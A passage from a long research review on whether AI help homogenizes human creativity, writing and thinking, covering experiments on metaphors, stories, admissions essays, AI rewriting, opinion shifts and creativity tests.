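The explanations did become more alike. When Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors and explanations together, polishing raised similarity by 0.046 and AI ideas raised it by 0.028, a difference that could be due to chance. This may not matter to someone who only wants the metaphors, but polishing could do more harm to personal writing, such as the Diwali essays in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

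AI ideas also improved the ratings of individual writers' metaphors. A separate group of 351 people rated the metaphors from 0 to 100 without knowing who had used AI. For native speakers, AI ideas raised the scores for novelty and surprise by 4.8 points and those for aptness and explanation by 3.1. Polishing raised the same scores by 2.9 and 3.2 points, so native speakers could get most of the benefit without making the metaphors noticeably more alike. Non-native speakers had a harder choice because polishing did not clearly improve either set of scores. AI ideas raised their scores for aptness and explanation by 3.7 points but had no clear effect on novelty.

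Dong and Yakura conclude that AI ideas improved the worst metaphors but not the best. This conclusion fits the results for non-native speakers, whose novelty scores rose only toward the bottom of the range. It fits the results for native speakers less well, because their scores rose by 7.5 points at the 10th percentile and also by 4.5 points at the 90th.

### Non-native speakers and simulated writers

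Without AI, the non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than the native speakers', with an average similarity of 0.398 compared with 0.421. With AI ideas, the averages were 0.451 and 0.457, a difference that could be due to chance. Dong and Yakura also tested whether the gap between the groups had changed, but the result was inconclusive (*p* = 0.284), so the study doesn't establish that AI removed the non-native speakers' advantage.

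With polishing, the non-native speakers' metaphors remained more varied, at 0.409 compared with 0.426. There is some doubt about what these writers saw, because the GPT-4o instructions printed in the supplement include offering them metaphors as well as explanations, which may be a copying error. This doesn't affect the main finding, because the comparison that gave 0.007 is between native speakers, and the instructions for them forbade any hint about the metaphor.

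Non-native speakers who used AI could talk to it in their own language and have it translate their answers into English, and 84 of 228 people did so. Across both kinds of AI help, the average similarity was 0.442 for native English speakers, 0.427 for non-native speakers who used English and 0.421 for those who used their own language. Dong and Yakura preregistered this comparison as exploratory and decided only later to test for a trend across the three groups.

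The trend was statistically significant (*p* = 0.015), but most of it comes from the difference between native and non-native speakers. The remaining change, from 0.427 to 0.421, is small. People also chose which language to use, so those who chose their own may have been different to begin with. Assigning the language at random would be a fairly easy way to settle the question.

Dong and Yakura tested whether AI models could match the variety of people's ideas by simulating those people. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27b a description of each participant, including age, education, native language and political orientation, and had each model write metaphors as that person. Every simulated pool of metaphors was less varied than every human pool, even the one from people who had received AI ideas. Claude's pool was the most varied of the simulations, and it was 75.3%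 as diverse as the pool from people working alone.

Two adjustments helped, but not enough. All three models produced more varied metaphors when the simulated non-native speakers wrote in their own languages first. Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often, also increased diversity, but the gains leveled off before reaching the human range. Only GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2.0 got past that plateau, but 14.3% of its words were gibberish and more than a quarter of its answers didn't follow the required format. Random strings have little in common, so a high diversity score is meaningful only if the text makes sense. Dong and Yakura acknowledge that newer models may do better.

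### Suggestions from ten personas

Simulated people may be more useful as a source of suggestions than as substitutes for real writers. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) suspected that Doshi and Hauser's stories had converged because GPT-4 received the same request every time. They sent one of those requests 30 times and got very similar plots, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9099.

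They then had a model invent ten personas with different cultures, interests and styles of thinking, and had GPT-4o write 30 plots as each. Plots by the same persona had an average similarity of 87.41, compared with 82.93 for plots by different personas. The most distinctive persona was Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean. In one of his plots, space travelers had to learn an alien language through balloon animals.

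In the main experiment, 97 people in the United Kingdom wrote stories with no AI plot, with access to one, or with access to up to five, with the plots drawn at random from the 300. Wan and Kalman found that similarity decreased by 0.49 points with access to one plot and by 0.36 with access to up to five, whereas Doshi and Hauser had found increases. Neither decrease differs reliably from zero, but the margins of error are narrow enough that increases as large as Doshi and Hauser's look unlikely.

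It is less clear whether the personas made the stories more varied than unaided ones. When Wan and Kalman compared stories in pairs, those written with access to one plot were more varied than those written without AI (*p* = 0.019). When they used a more cautious method, averaging each story's similarity to the others, the difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.064). They calculate that a reliable answer would take about 165 participants.

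The experiment also had no group that received plots from a single repeated request, so the case for personas rests on a comparison with Doshi and Hauser's experiment, which used an older model and different participants. Because the results concern variety, they don't show whether the stories kept the higher ratings that made AI plots attractive. The explanation is still plausible, since it agrees with Padmakumar and He's finding that essays converged only when the model's suggestions were repetitive.

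### Where a person enters the process

In the experiments so far, a person wrote the final text. AI systems can now do most of a creative job, with a person in only one role, so it matters which role that is. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the roles a person could take by passing stories down a chain. One contributor wrote a plan, another wrote a draft from it, and others then reviewed and revised the draft twice. Each contributor was either a different person or a separate run of GPT-4 Turbo.

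The experiment produced 427 story versions with contributions from 333 people. Another 227 people rated the stories from 1 to 7. Stories made entirely by AI averaged 5.10 for creativity, compared with 4.35 for stories made entirely by people. But the AI stories were less diverse, scoring 0.19 compared with 0.53 for the human stories. Diversity was measured as one minus the average similarity to other stories on the same prompt. Li and colleagues then gave people a single role in otherwise automated chains.

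| What people did | Human turns per story | Diversity of final stories |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 1 | 0.358 |
| Wrote the draft | 1 | 0.278 |
| Reviewed | 2 | 0.214 |
| Revised | 2 | 0.401 |

Human reviewers made almost no difference to diversity. They could only comment, and the AI that revised the story often ignored their comments. Human revisers made the most difference, partly because no AI rewrote the story after them. But they also had two turns, so the table doesn't show that one human revision affects diversity more than one human plan.

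Drafts were about equally varied whether a person had written the plan or the draft. After two rounds of AI revision, however, diversity had fallen by 0.04 in the chains where a person wrote the plan and by 0.076 in those where a person wrote the draft.

Li and colleagues offer a likely reason, based on their comparison of all-human and all-AI chains. They used another language model to classify what each contributor did to the story. About 44% of the AI's operations reworded something and 10% added detail, whereas people more often removed or transformed parts of the plot. If AI revision mostly leaves the plot alone, a person who decides the plot will have a more lasting influence than one who decides the wording. This fits Dong and Yakura's finding that polishing preserved metaphors but made the explanations more alike.

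Li and colleagues recommend human planning because it increased diversity while preserving the creativity of AI stories. The evidence that it preserved creativity is weaker, because with about 24 chains in each condition, the creativity ratings of stories with human plans did not differ reliably from those of either all-AI or all-human stories.

A person working alone with a chatbot can also come up with her own ideas before using it. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for arguments supporting a health claim, for example that urine doesn't soothe a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to save three ideas of their own first. The second group ended up with ideas that overlapped 0.75 standard deviations less with the AI's.

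The experiment's design explains part of that difference, because nobody can copy a suggestion before seeing it. The people who thought first also listed more ideas, 5.6 on average compared with 3.9, but this could be chance (*p* = 0.063). The range of each person's own ideas didn't clearly differ.

Qin and colleagues did not compare different people's ideas, so their experiment did not directly measure homogenization. If a chatbot gives everyone similar suggestions, ideas that differ more from those suggestions should also differ more from each other, but that still needs testing. Participants who thought first also rated their ownership of the ideas higher than those who started with AI (5.0 compared with 4.0 on a seven-point scale), as well as their confidence in their own creativity (5.3 compared with 4.6, also on a seven-point scale).

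### AI ideas in a group

People also come across AI ideas they didn't ask for, in advertisements, posts and colleagues' documents. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, studied this with 844 volunteers, who thought of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tire or a bottle. Before answering, each volunteer ranked a set of example ideas by creativity.

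In the control condition, all six examples came from other people. In the other conditions, a few or many came from ChatGPT, with or without an AI label. Each new answer became an example for the next participants in the same condition, so the researchers could track how ideas spread along chains of 20 people.

Diversity rose when people saw many AI ideas. The effect was 0.31 when the ideas were labeled and 0.26 when they were not, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no difference. When people saw only a few AI ideas, the effect was 0.11 for unlabeled ideas, and diversity did not clearly rise for labeled ones. Seeing AI ideas did not make people's individual ideas more creative, as scored by a program trained to imitate human ratings of originality.

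The two studies used different baselines, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of Doshi and Hauser's. Doshi and Hauser's control group saw nobody else's ideas, while Ashkinaze and colleagues' control participants saw six, and their answers became more alike as each chain went on. This convergence disappeared when many of the examples came from AI. The AI ideas seem to have helped by bringing in material from outside the group, which kept people from repeating variations of their predecessors' answers.

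So the experiment doesn't show that AI ideas are better for variety than having no examples at all. It also doesn't show that AI was necessary, because uses for a tire taken from an old survey would also come from outside the chain and might have worked just as well. But the control condition is a realistic baseline for a team that already shares ideas as it works, and adding many AI suggestions may be an easy way to keep that team's discussion from narrowing.

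### Professional Go players

AI has also brought new ideas to professional Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The study measures the quality of each move by comparing the player's resulting chance of winning with the chance they would have had if they had played a superhuman program's choice.

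Professionals made better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also more often made moves that had not occurred in earlier games, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play. The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, but given the timing, the programs probably contributed to the change.

The effect of Go programs on human players is not a good guide to how chatbots will affect stories. A Go program can estimate how likely any move is to win, so a player who sees a bizarre move can check whether it is good and study what happens next. No program can evaluate the opening of a novel this way. Go programs also improved by playing against themselves, which let them discover strong moves that human players had traditionally dismissed, whereas language models learn mainly from what people have already written.

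Players also have to play serious games without the program. They can memorize the openings it rates highest, but their opponents can prepare for those, which puts predictable players at a disadvantage. Most writers don't have an opponent who benefits from predicting their next sentence.

The Go study also compares moves with those in past games, not with those other professionals are playing at the same time, so it doesn't measure collective diversity. If every player replaced the same old openings with the same new ones, play could become both newer and more uniform.

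### Will people choose the uses that preserve variety?

Knowing how to preserve variety doesn't help much if people have little reason to do it. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, explored this problem with a computer simulation. In their model, people learn a skill by imitating the most skilled person they can find. Most do worse than their model, but a few do better by luck or experiment, and the next generation imitates them. If the best person has skill $z$, each learner's skill comes from a bell-like distribution with a long upper tail:

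$$z' \sim \text{Gumbel}(z - \alpha,\ \beta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the typical loss in copying and $\beta$ is the spread of the results. Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both, slightly for people who use it for advice but do most of the work themselves, and greatly for people who have it do most of the work.

The conflict between the individual and the group follows from this distribution. The average learner ends up at $z - \alpha + 0.577\beta$, whereas the best of $N$ learners ends up, on average, at $z - \alpha + \beta(\ln N + 0.577)$. The spread, $\beta$, therefore matters much more for the best learner than for the average one, and the difference grows with the population. The table below uses one of the paper's comparisons, in which advice cuts $\alpha$ by 20% and $\beta$ by 5%, while having AI do the work halves both. The starting values of 1,000 learners, $\alpha = 5$ and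 $\beta = 1$ are invented.

| Use of AI | Average learner, relative to $z$ | Best learner, relative to $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| For advice | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| To do most of the work | −2.2 | +1.2 |

In the simulation, handing the work to AI gave the average person the best results but the best learner the smallest improvement, which left the next generation less to build on. Populations that handed over the work were ahead at first, and those that used AI for advice overtook them after 18 generations. But when people could copy the habits of anyone who was doing better, everyone ended up handing over the work. Using AI for advice could win only if people learned mostly within separate groups, because groups with more variety could then outperform the others.

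Zhong and colleagues' simulation assumes that AI reduces variety, so it isn't evidence that AI does. It gives a reason why a harmful habit could spread even though everyone would eventually be better off without it. The ratings in Dong and Yakura's experiment suggest that the incentive to take ideas from AI is real but sometimes weak, since native speakers gained nearly as much from polishing.

The simulated people also care only about skill, whereas real people often want to be different from each other. Some scholars of cultural evolution, the study of how ideas and customs spread and change, therefore doubt that AI will make culture uniform. *Nature* covered this debate on 1 September 2026 in a feature called "Bland new world". According to *AI与人* (刘, 2026), a report on the feature in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, the cognitive anthropologist Alberto Acerbi points to the history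 of globalization, in which some large-scale measures of diversity, such as the number of languages, have declined, but new cultures have kept emerging on a small scale.

According to the report, the desire to be distinctive also makes culture resilient, especially when people worry that others will mistake their writing for a machine's. The report describes a growing number of people who deliberately avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI.

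Globalization is a reasonable precedent, but the growth of new small cultures doesn't show that they make up for the languages that disappear. Avoiding AI's favorite words also helps resist sameness, but only the sameness that people can recognize. A writer who has learned which phrases sound like ChatGPT still can't see how many other users received the same plot.

Even seeing other people's ideas may not be enough to keep ideas varied. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed their control participants six earlier answers and asked for something unusual or different, and the answers still became more alike. The Chinese report describes a study of more than 400,000 scientific papers, which grew more similar in content and style after ChatGPT's release. That trend is weaker evidence than an experiment, for the reasons Liu and Shu give, but we would not expect it if scientists were successfully resisting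 uniformity. A more direct test of the reply would be to tell people how common their idea is before they submit it and count how many change it.

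## Does AI change how people think, or only what they write?

Three people who paste in the same planter idea from an AI produce similar texts, but they don't necessarily think alike. Better evidence of a change in thinking would be that their ideas stay more alike than other people's after they stop using the AI, or that their opinions shift after they write with it.

Researchers have also looked for texts that share ideas but differ in wording. Finding them shows that the writers share more than a style. But this is weaker evidence about thinking than a test people take without AI, because people can copy an idea from AI as easily as a phrase.

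### Admissions essays before and after ChatGPT

American colleges often ask applicants for a personal statement, a short essay about their own life. Applicants have good reason to sound unlike everyone else. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared statements from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, written by 372,793 applicants to four US universities. They treated the four universities as four natural experiments.

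The study analyzed the essays at three levels. In an essay about learning to cook with a grandmother, for example, the vocabulary may be varied or repetitive. Each sentence may add something new, or several may restate the same lesson about patience. The essay as a whole may be unusual, or may resemble thousands of others in which a relative teaches the applicant patience.

After ChatGPT's release, the words in applicants' essays became more varied, but the sentences within each essay became closer in meaning, and so did the essays to one another. Moon and colleagues had predicted this combination, which they call "semantic disjunction". It appeared across many kinds of applicants and was strongest among those from minority groups. It also remained when the researchers added data beyond the 83,160 applicants covered in the first draft, *Impersonal Statements*.

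Raters nevertheless judged the later essays more creative. According to *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, an earlier version of the paper, two opposing effects explain this. A mediation analysis, which splits a total effect into the routes by which it might have come about, can be written in simplified form as

$$\text{change in rating} = a_w b_w + a_c b_c$$

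Here $a_w$ is the change in word diversity after ChatGPT's release, and $b_w$ is how much ratings rise with word diversity. The terms $a_c$ and $b_c$ are the same quantities for the diversity of ideas. With invented figures, suppose word diversity rises by 0.3 standard deviations and ratings rise by 0.5 points per standard deviation, which adds 0.15 points. If idea diversity falls by 0.2 standard deviations and ratings rise with it by 0.3 points per standard deviation, that subtracts 0.06 points. Ratings then rise by 0.09 points although the ideas have become less varied.

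This kind of analysis relies on correlations across essays, so it can overstate the effect of vocabulary. An essay with a rich vocabulary probably also has fewer mistakes and a clearer structure, and raters may be responding to those. An experiment that changed only the vocabulary of otherwise identical essays would show whether vocabulary itself affects the ratings.

Moon and colleagues found that even when human and AI raters considered many essays together, word diversity outweighed the loss of ideas in their ratings. Showing raters the whole pool is therefore not a reliable way to get them to notice sameness, which is also a problem for anyone who wants to use such ratings as a reward in training.

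### What else changed after 2022

A before-and-after comparison alone cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change. The essays might already have been converging, or the pandemic might have given applicants similar experiences to write about. A later draft of *Impersonal Statements* reports ruling out both explanations through several checks, including event-time analyses, which track a measure period by period to see whether a change began before the event.

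Other events after ChatGPT's release are harder to rule out this way. In June 2023, for example, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious college admissions but left applicants free to write about how race had affected their lives. If this led more minority applicants to write about the same subject, their essays would have become more alike even without AI. That could explain why the trends were strongest in this group, although it wouldn't obviously explain the richer vocabulary. A clear shift in the essays due in January 2023, before the ruling, would count against this explanation.

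The comparison also depends on when applicants started using AI. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026), a separate study of 81,663 applications from 2020 to 2024, estimates that the use of language models rose sharply in 2024. If the four universities saw the same pattern, many of the essays labeled "after ChatGPT" contain no AI text, so the comparison would understate AI's effect on an essay. Any change that was already complete in early 2023 would also need another explanation.

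Moon and colleagues therefore ran three controlled experiments, some of them with applicants from the natural experiments. AI use again made words more varied and ideas less varied. This is much stronger evidence that AI can cause the pattern, but it doesn't show how much of the change in real admissions essays came from AI.

The experiments also point to a mechanism. When people write, varied words tend to go with varied ideas, presumably because people with more to say need more words. In language models' writing, this association was weaker or even reversed. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, which shares several authors with the admissions study, found a similar mismatch between creativity scores and rare ideas. Readers who have learned from human writing to treat a varied vocabulary as a sign of varied ideas can therefore be misled by AI writing.

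None of this shows that the applicants think more alike than their predecessors did. An applicant may have had an unusual life and unusual views about it, then accepted an outline from the program that turned both into a familiar story. The study shows that the similarity extends beyond phrasing, but all of it could still come from the program.

### When AI rewrites a finished text

A different approach starts with text that people have already written. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish or rephrase 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT's release. The work appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 and draws on more than 880,000 texts altogether.

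The researchers scored each text for writing complexity, then calculated the variance of these scores, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Rewriting reduced the variance by 21 to 50%, depending on the dataset and model. The variance fell most when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories, from 0.0091 to 0.0045.

The variance clearly fell in ten of the twelve combinations of model, instruction and type of text in the main results. In another, it fell by an amount that could have been due to chance. In the last, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose by 23%. This rise was not statistically significant in one test (*p* = 0.066), but the paper's 95% confidence interval for the same comparison suggests a real increase. The models are several generations old, and newer ones may change less of the text when they edit.

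The rewritten texts kept their meaning, at least by the researchers' measure, which was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each text and its rewrite. For 87% of the pairs, it was above 0.95. That result would be easier to interpret if we knew the typical similarity between unrelated texts with the same encoder. Still, the rewritten examples in the paper do preserve what happens. In one, a prisoner strapped to a chair is still strapped to it and can still twist from side to side.

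Some information about the writer disappeared, however. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess writers' traits from their texts, and the programs did about six percentage points worse on the rewritten versions. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy for age group fell from 0.351 to 0.260, compared with 0.244 for random guessing. For gender it fell from 0.694 to 0.623, still well above the random score of 0.495. The errors were also skewed, with the programs often classifying Republicans' texts as written by Democrats.

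These drops may overstate the loss because the programs were trained only on the original texts. AI rewriting could change the form of some clues without removing them, and a program trained on rewritten texts might recover them.

A similar caution applies to the claim that rewriting breaks established links between words and personality. In the original texts, extraverts used slightly more pronouns, with a correlation of 0.064. After rewriting, the correlation fell only slightly, to 0.055, but the researchers count the link as lost because it was no longer statistically significant. Other links changed more. For example, the effect size for the link between gender and negative emotion words fell from 0.25 to 0.09.

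In this experiment, models rewrote texts that people had finished years earlier. The writers took no part in the rewriting, so it could not have changed how they thought, yet the texts became more uniform. This is unusually clear evidence that a pool of texts can homogenize without any change in the writers' thinking.

The researchers also looked for the same effect in ordinary use. The variance in complexity declined after ChatGPT's release in 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science abstracts. In the abstracts, the variance was already falling before the release and fell faster afterward. A rising share of text that a detector classified as AI-written predicted later declines in variance for the Reddit stories and the abstracts, but not for the news articles.

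That prediction is suggestive at best. For Reddit, the statistical model used 20 months of past values to explain a series only 83 months long, so it could easily have fit noise. Without random assignment, changes in who posts or what they write about could also have contributed.

### How both findings can hold

The two studies seem to contradict each other. Moon and colleagues found more variety in wording but less in content, while Sourati and colleagues found that wording became less varied and content stayed the same.

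"Variety on the surface" can mean the diversity of words within a single essay or the variance in complexity between essays. In an invented example, three applicants' essays score 50, 60 and 70 for vocabulary without AI, and 62, 70 and 78 with it. Every essay's vocabulary is richer with AI, and the mean rises from 60 to 70. But the variance falls by 36%, from 66.7 to 42.7, because the weakest essay gains the most. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* found a similar convergence in the surface features of admissions essays after 2023.

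The difference in content probably comes from what people ask the AI to do. In the rewriting experiment, the models received a complete text that already contained the ideas. An applicant with a blank page can ask for a topic, an outline or a whole draft, and the AI then supplies ideas as well as words. Dong and Yakura found the same contrast within one experiment, where AI ideas made people's metaphors more alike but AI polishing mostly affected the explanations.

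If applicants had used AI only to copy-edit, their ideas should have stayed about as varied as before. They didn't, which suggests that some applicants let AI choose what to write about, or that something other than AI changed their choices.

### What remains when the AI is gone

The most direct test is to take the AI away. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) followed 61 university students for a week. Each day they had three minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object, then unlimited time to solve a product design problem, such as adding a function to virtual reality glasses. Everyone worked alone on the first and seventh days. On the five days in between, 31 randomly chosen students had ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, and the other 30 continued alone. A month after the experiment, a survey asked the students for uses for a sponge, again without ChatGPT.

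The researchers collected 427 product solutions, exactly seven for each of these 61 students, so apparently none dropped out during the week. They do not report how many students answered the follow-up survey.

On the sixth day, the novelty ratings of the ideas from students using ChatGPT added up to 39.8 on average, compared with 14.8 for the control group. On the seventh day, without ChatGPT, the totals were 17.6 and 13.0, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.053). Most of the advantage had disappeared by the next day, as one would expect if the AI had supplied the ideas rather than taught the students to find them.

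The similarity of the ideas did not return to normal so neatly. These are the average cosine similarities for the uses of objects.

| Day | ChatGPT group had ChatGPT? | Control group | ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 6 | Yes | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 7 | No | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30 | No | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The gap between the groups was 0.15 on the last day with ChatGPT, 0.03 the next day and 0.06 a month later. Liu and colleagues conclude that using ChatGPT made the students' ideas more alike and that this effect lasted.

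This is some of the best available evidence that AI changes thinking, but it is fragile. The researchers report that the final gap is highly significant (*p* ≤ 0.001), but they don't explain how their test accounted for each idea appearing in many pairs. If it treated the pairs as independent, as Agarwal and colleagues' test did, the true uncertainty is larger. One or two students with unusual ideas could account for much of a 0.06 difference between groups of about 30.

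It is also odd that the gap doubled over a month when an effect of the experiment should have faded. The objects differed, so the sponge may have revealed a difference that the earlier object did not. Or the students who had spent five days with ChatGPT may have kept using it more than the others did, or even used it for the survey, which took place outside the controlled week.

Even if the difference is real, it might be only in phrasing. People who have read hundreds of ChatGPT's answers may start to describe their own ideas in its style, which would make the embeddings of their answers more similar. Liu and colleagues also found more repeated strings of characters in the former ChatGPT users' answers at both later tests. Sorting the sponge ideas into concept groups would show whether the students had the same ideas or only used the same words.

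De Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis offers another hint that homogenization persists, though PsyPost notes that it rests on only a few studies. A convincing test would need several hundred people, a supervised follow-up and several new objects. It should also include a group that spends the same five days reading ideas from one shared set of human answers. Without that group, researchers couldn't tell whether an effect came from AI or from everyone having seen the same examples.

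### Does creativity fall below where it started?

Some accounts make the stronger claim that people end up less creative than they were before they used AI. In *AI makes you more creative. Until you stop*, Ghauri (2026) describes a study of 419,000 academic papers from before and after ChatGPT's release. Authors who used AI published more, and in higher-ranked journals. Ghauri reports that when researchers "removed the AI", creativity dropped below its starting point, leaving a "creativity scar".

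The 419,000 published papers cannot show what happens when ChatGPT is taken away, because no one withdrew it from the researchers who wrote them. Any finding about its removal has to come from a separate experiment. The comparison between researchers has a problem too, since those who adopted AI early may already have been more productive or ambitious.

Liu and colleagues' experiment did remove the AI, and the students who had used ChatGPT showed no sign of falling below the control group afterward. On the seventh day, when they thought of uses for objects, their ideas scored slightly higher than the control group's on novelty and almost the same on usefulness. The paper's results for the follow-up a month later are inconsistent. The text reports no difference in novelty, with averages of 2.56 and 2.40, but a table lists an advantage of 3.69 points for the former ChatGPT users (*p* = 0.038).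 One set of figures may average the ratings of a person's ideas while the other adds them up.

Five days may be too short to lose a skill. *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis* proposes that sustained reliance on AI weakens people's ability to come up with ideas, much as satellite navigation seems to weaken their sense of direction. It presents this as a hypothesis and outlines how to test it. Losing this ability would also be different from homogenization, because people who are out of practice might have fewer and worse ideas that are still quite unlike each other's.

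### Suggestions that shift opinions

Opinions are easier to test because researchers can ask about them separately from the text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, people wrote a social media post with a writing assistant. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani describe the models as engineered to present social media in a positive or negative light. A control group wrote without a model.

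*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) found that people who wrote with a biased AI assistant were more likely to take its side in their posts. Laziness doesn't seem to explain this, because the effect also appeared among people who spent five minutes on a five-sentence post, which was ample time to write their own views.

The two groups also differed in an attitude survey they took after writing. People answered the survey themselves, so the model could not have filled in the answers. This is direct evidence that AI suggestions can change what people report believing, not just what they write. But the survey doesn't show whether the new opinions lasted for weeks.

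*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might happen. Autocomplete draws a writer's attention to its suggestions just as she is deciding what to say next. She then adapts a suggestion to her own tone and experience, so its framing of the issue becomes part of her reasoning. The paper compares this with news coverage, which can influence which issues people consider important without telling them what to conclude. It acknowledges that its evidence is not strictly causal, so it offers a plausible explanation for the earlier result but does not independently confirm it.

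A shift in opinion is also not the same as homogenization. If a model moves everyone one point to the left on a ten-point scale, people disagree exactly as much as they did before. Their views converge only if those furthest from the model move the most. Suppose that each person moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from her own view $x$ to the model's view $m$:

$$x' = (1-\lambda)x + \lambda m$$

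The variance of opinions then shrinks by a factor of $(1-\lambda)^2$. If everyone moved 10% of the way, it would fall by 19%. But this assumes everyone uses a model whose suggestions favor the same view. In the experiment, the models' suggestions favored opposite sides, which could just as well make people's opinions diverge. Whether biased suggestions make a society's opinions more uniform therefore depends on how many different models people use and whether those models are biased in the same direction.

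### Is reasoning itself becoming standardized?

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) make the broadest claim. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, they argue that language models standardize people's language, perspectives and ways of reasoning. The evidence on language includes the rewriting experiment, and the evidence on perspectives includes the study of the biased writing assistant. The argument about reasoning has several steps, some much better supported than others.

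| Step in the argument | Evidence | Direct? |
|---|---|---|
| People reason in different ways | Children from different cultures group animals differently | Yes |
| Language models' answers vary less than people's | Repeated tests of models | Yes, for the models tested |
| People's ideas become more alike when they use AI | Experiments on creative tasks | Yes, but for texts |
| People take over the models' way of reasoning | Shifts in opinion, signs of lower mental engagement | No |
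| The change lasts without AI | An open question in the article | No |

Native American Menominee children often group animals by relationships such as a shared habitat, while European American children tend to group them by biological category. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani add that groups whose members approach problems differently can outperform groups of the most able individuals. They cite a mathematical model and simulation by Lu Hong and Scott Page, so the evidence shows that this can happen under certain conditions, not that it usually does.

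There is also fairly direct evidence that language models' answers vary less than people's. When many people independently estimate a quantity, their errors tend to cancel out, so the average can be surprisingly accurate. Language models asked to play the parts of many people instead gave nearly uniform, idealized answers. In another study, researchers gave GPT-3.5 questionnaires about values 1,000 times, at a setting that should produce varied answers, and its answers still varied much less than those of people from different cultures.

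The article also describes a task in which GPT-4o learned to classify vehicles by a rule with a few exceptions. Instructions to reason step by step made it four times slower to learn the correct labels, because it kept applying the rule to the exceptions. This is a good reason not to want a single style of reasoning everywhere, but the task tested only a model, so it doesn't show whether AI changes how people think.

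The argument that AI homogenizes thinking is weakest where it moves from models to people. Its evidence includes brain recordings that showed weaker connections between regions when people wrote with a language model than when they wrote alone or with a search engine. People using the model also remembered less of what they had written and felt less ownership of it. These results suggest that people did less of the thinking themselves, but they don't show that people thought more alike.

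A comparison in the article suggests that chatbots may have less effect than textbooks on how people think. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani accept that schools and books also spread standard ways of reasoning. They worry more about language models because a student has to absorb and adapt what a textbook teaches, whereas a chatbot can do the reasoning for her. But absorbing a method is how a person's own reasoning changes. A student who copies a chatbot's solution to a geometry problem may hand in the same proof as everyone else without learning the method.

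That would be bad for her education, and if she always relied on the chatbot, the decisions she made with it could become as standardized as the article warns. But her unaided reasoning might stay as idiosyncratic as ever, or simply get worse. The article lists the long-term effects on reasoning as an open question and notes the lack of studies that follow people over time.

Such a study would need problems that people can solve in more than one way, such as sorting animals, which can be grouped by habitat or by species. Researchers could record which method each participant uses, randomly give half the participants a chatbot for several months, and then test everyone on new problems without it. If the chatbot users had converged on fewer methods than the others, that would be direct evidence that their reasoning had become more alike.

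## How well do creativity tests measure human creativity?

Many experiments on AI and creativity use tests that psychologists designed for comparing people, such as listing uses for a brick. Doshi and Hauser used another, in which people name ten unrelated words, to distinguish more creative writers from less creative ones. Psychologists have argued since at least the 1970s about whether such tests measure creativity. People with higher scores do tend to achieve more creatively, but the link is too weak to predict much about any one person. A test that ranks individuals badly may still work well enough for an experiment that compares groups.

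### What the tests ask people to do

The brick question comes from the Alternative Uses Task, associated with J. P. Guilford, the psychologist who urged his colleagues in 1950 to study creativity. In *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021) gave students two minutes per object to list as many and as varied uses as they could for a brick, a paper clip, a newspaper, an ice tray and a rubber band. Two scorers counted each student's answers (fluency) and the number of different categories they fell into (flexibility). Using a rubber band as an eraser and to grip bottles would count as two categories, but using it to tie plastic bags and to group wires would count as one.

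The originality score depended on how many students in the sample gave the same answer.

| Share of the sample giving the answer | Points | Example for a rubber band |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | 0 | Tying up hair |
| 3 to 10% | 1 | String |
| 1 to 3% | 2 | Tourniquet |
| Under 1% | 3 | Dental floss |

Other researchers ignore rarity and have several raters, often undergraduates, judge how creative each answer is on a scale from 1 to 5.

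The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which E. Paul Torrance first published in 1966, build on Guilford's work. American schools use them to choose children for gifted programs. The verbal form has six written tasks, such as listing unusual uses for tin cans, and takes 45 minutes. The figural form has drawing tasks, such as completing ten unfinished figures, and takes 30 minutes. To score originality, a scorer checks each response against a printed list of common ones and gives a point to any relevant response that isn't on it. *What do educators need to know about the Torrance Tests of Creative* (Abdulla Alabbasi, Paek and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a child who turns a printed shape into a flower and gets no point, because many children draw flowers there.

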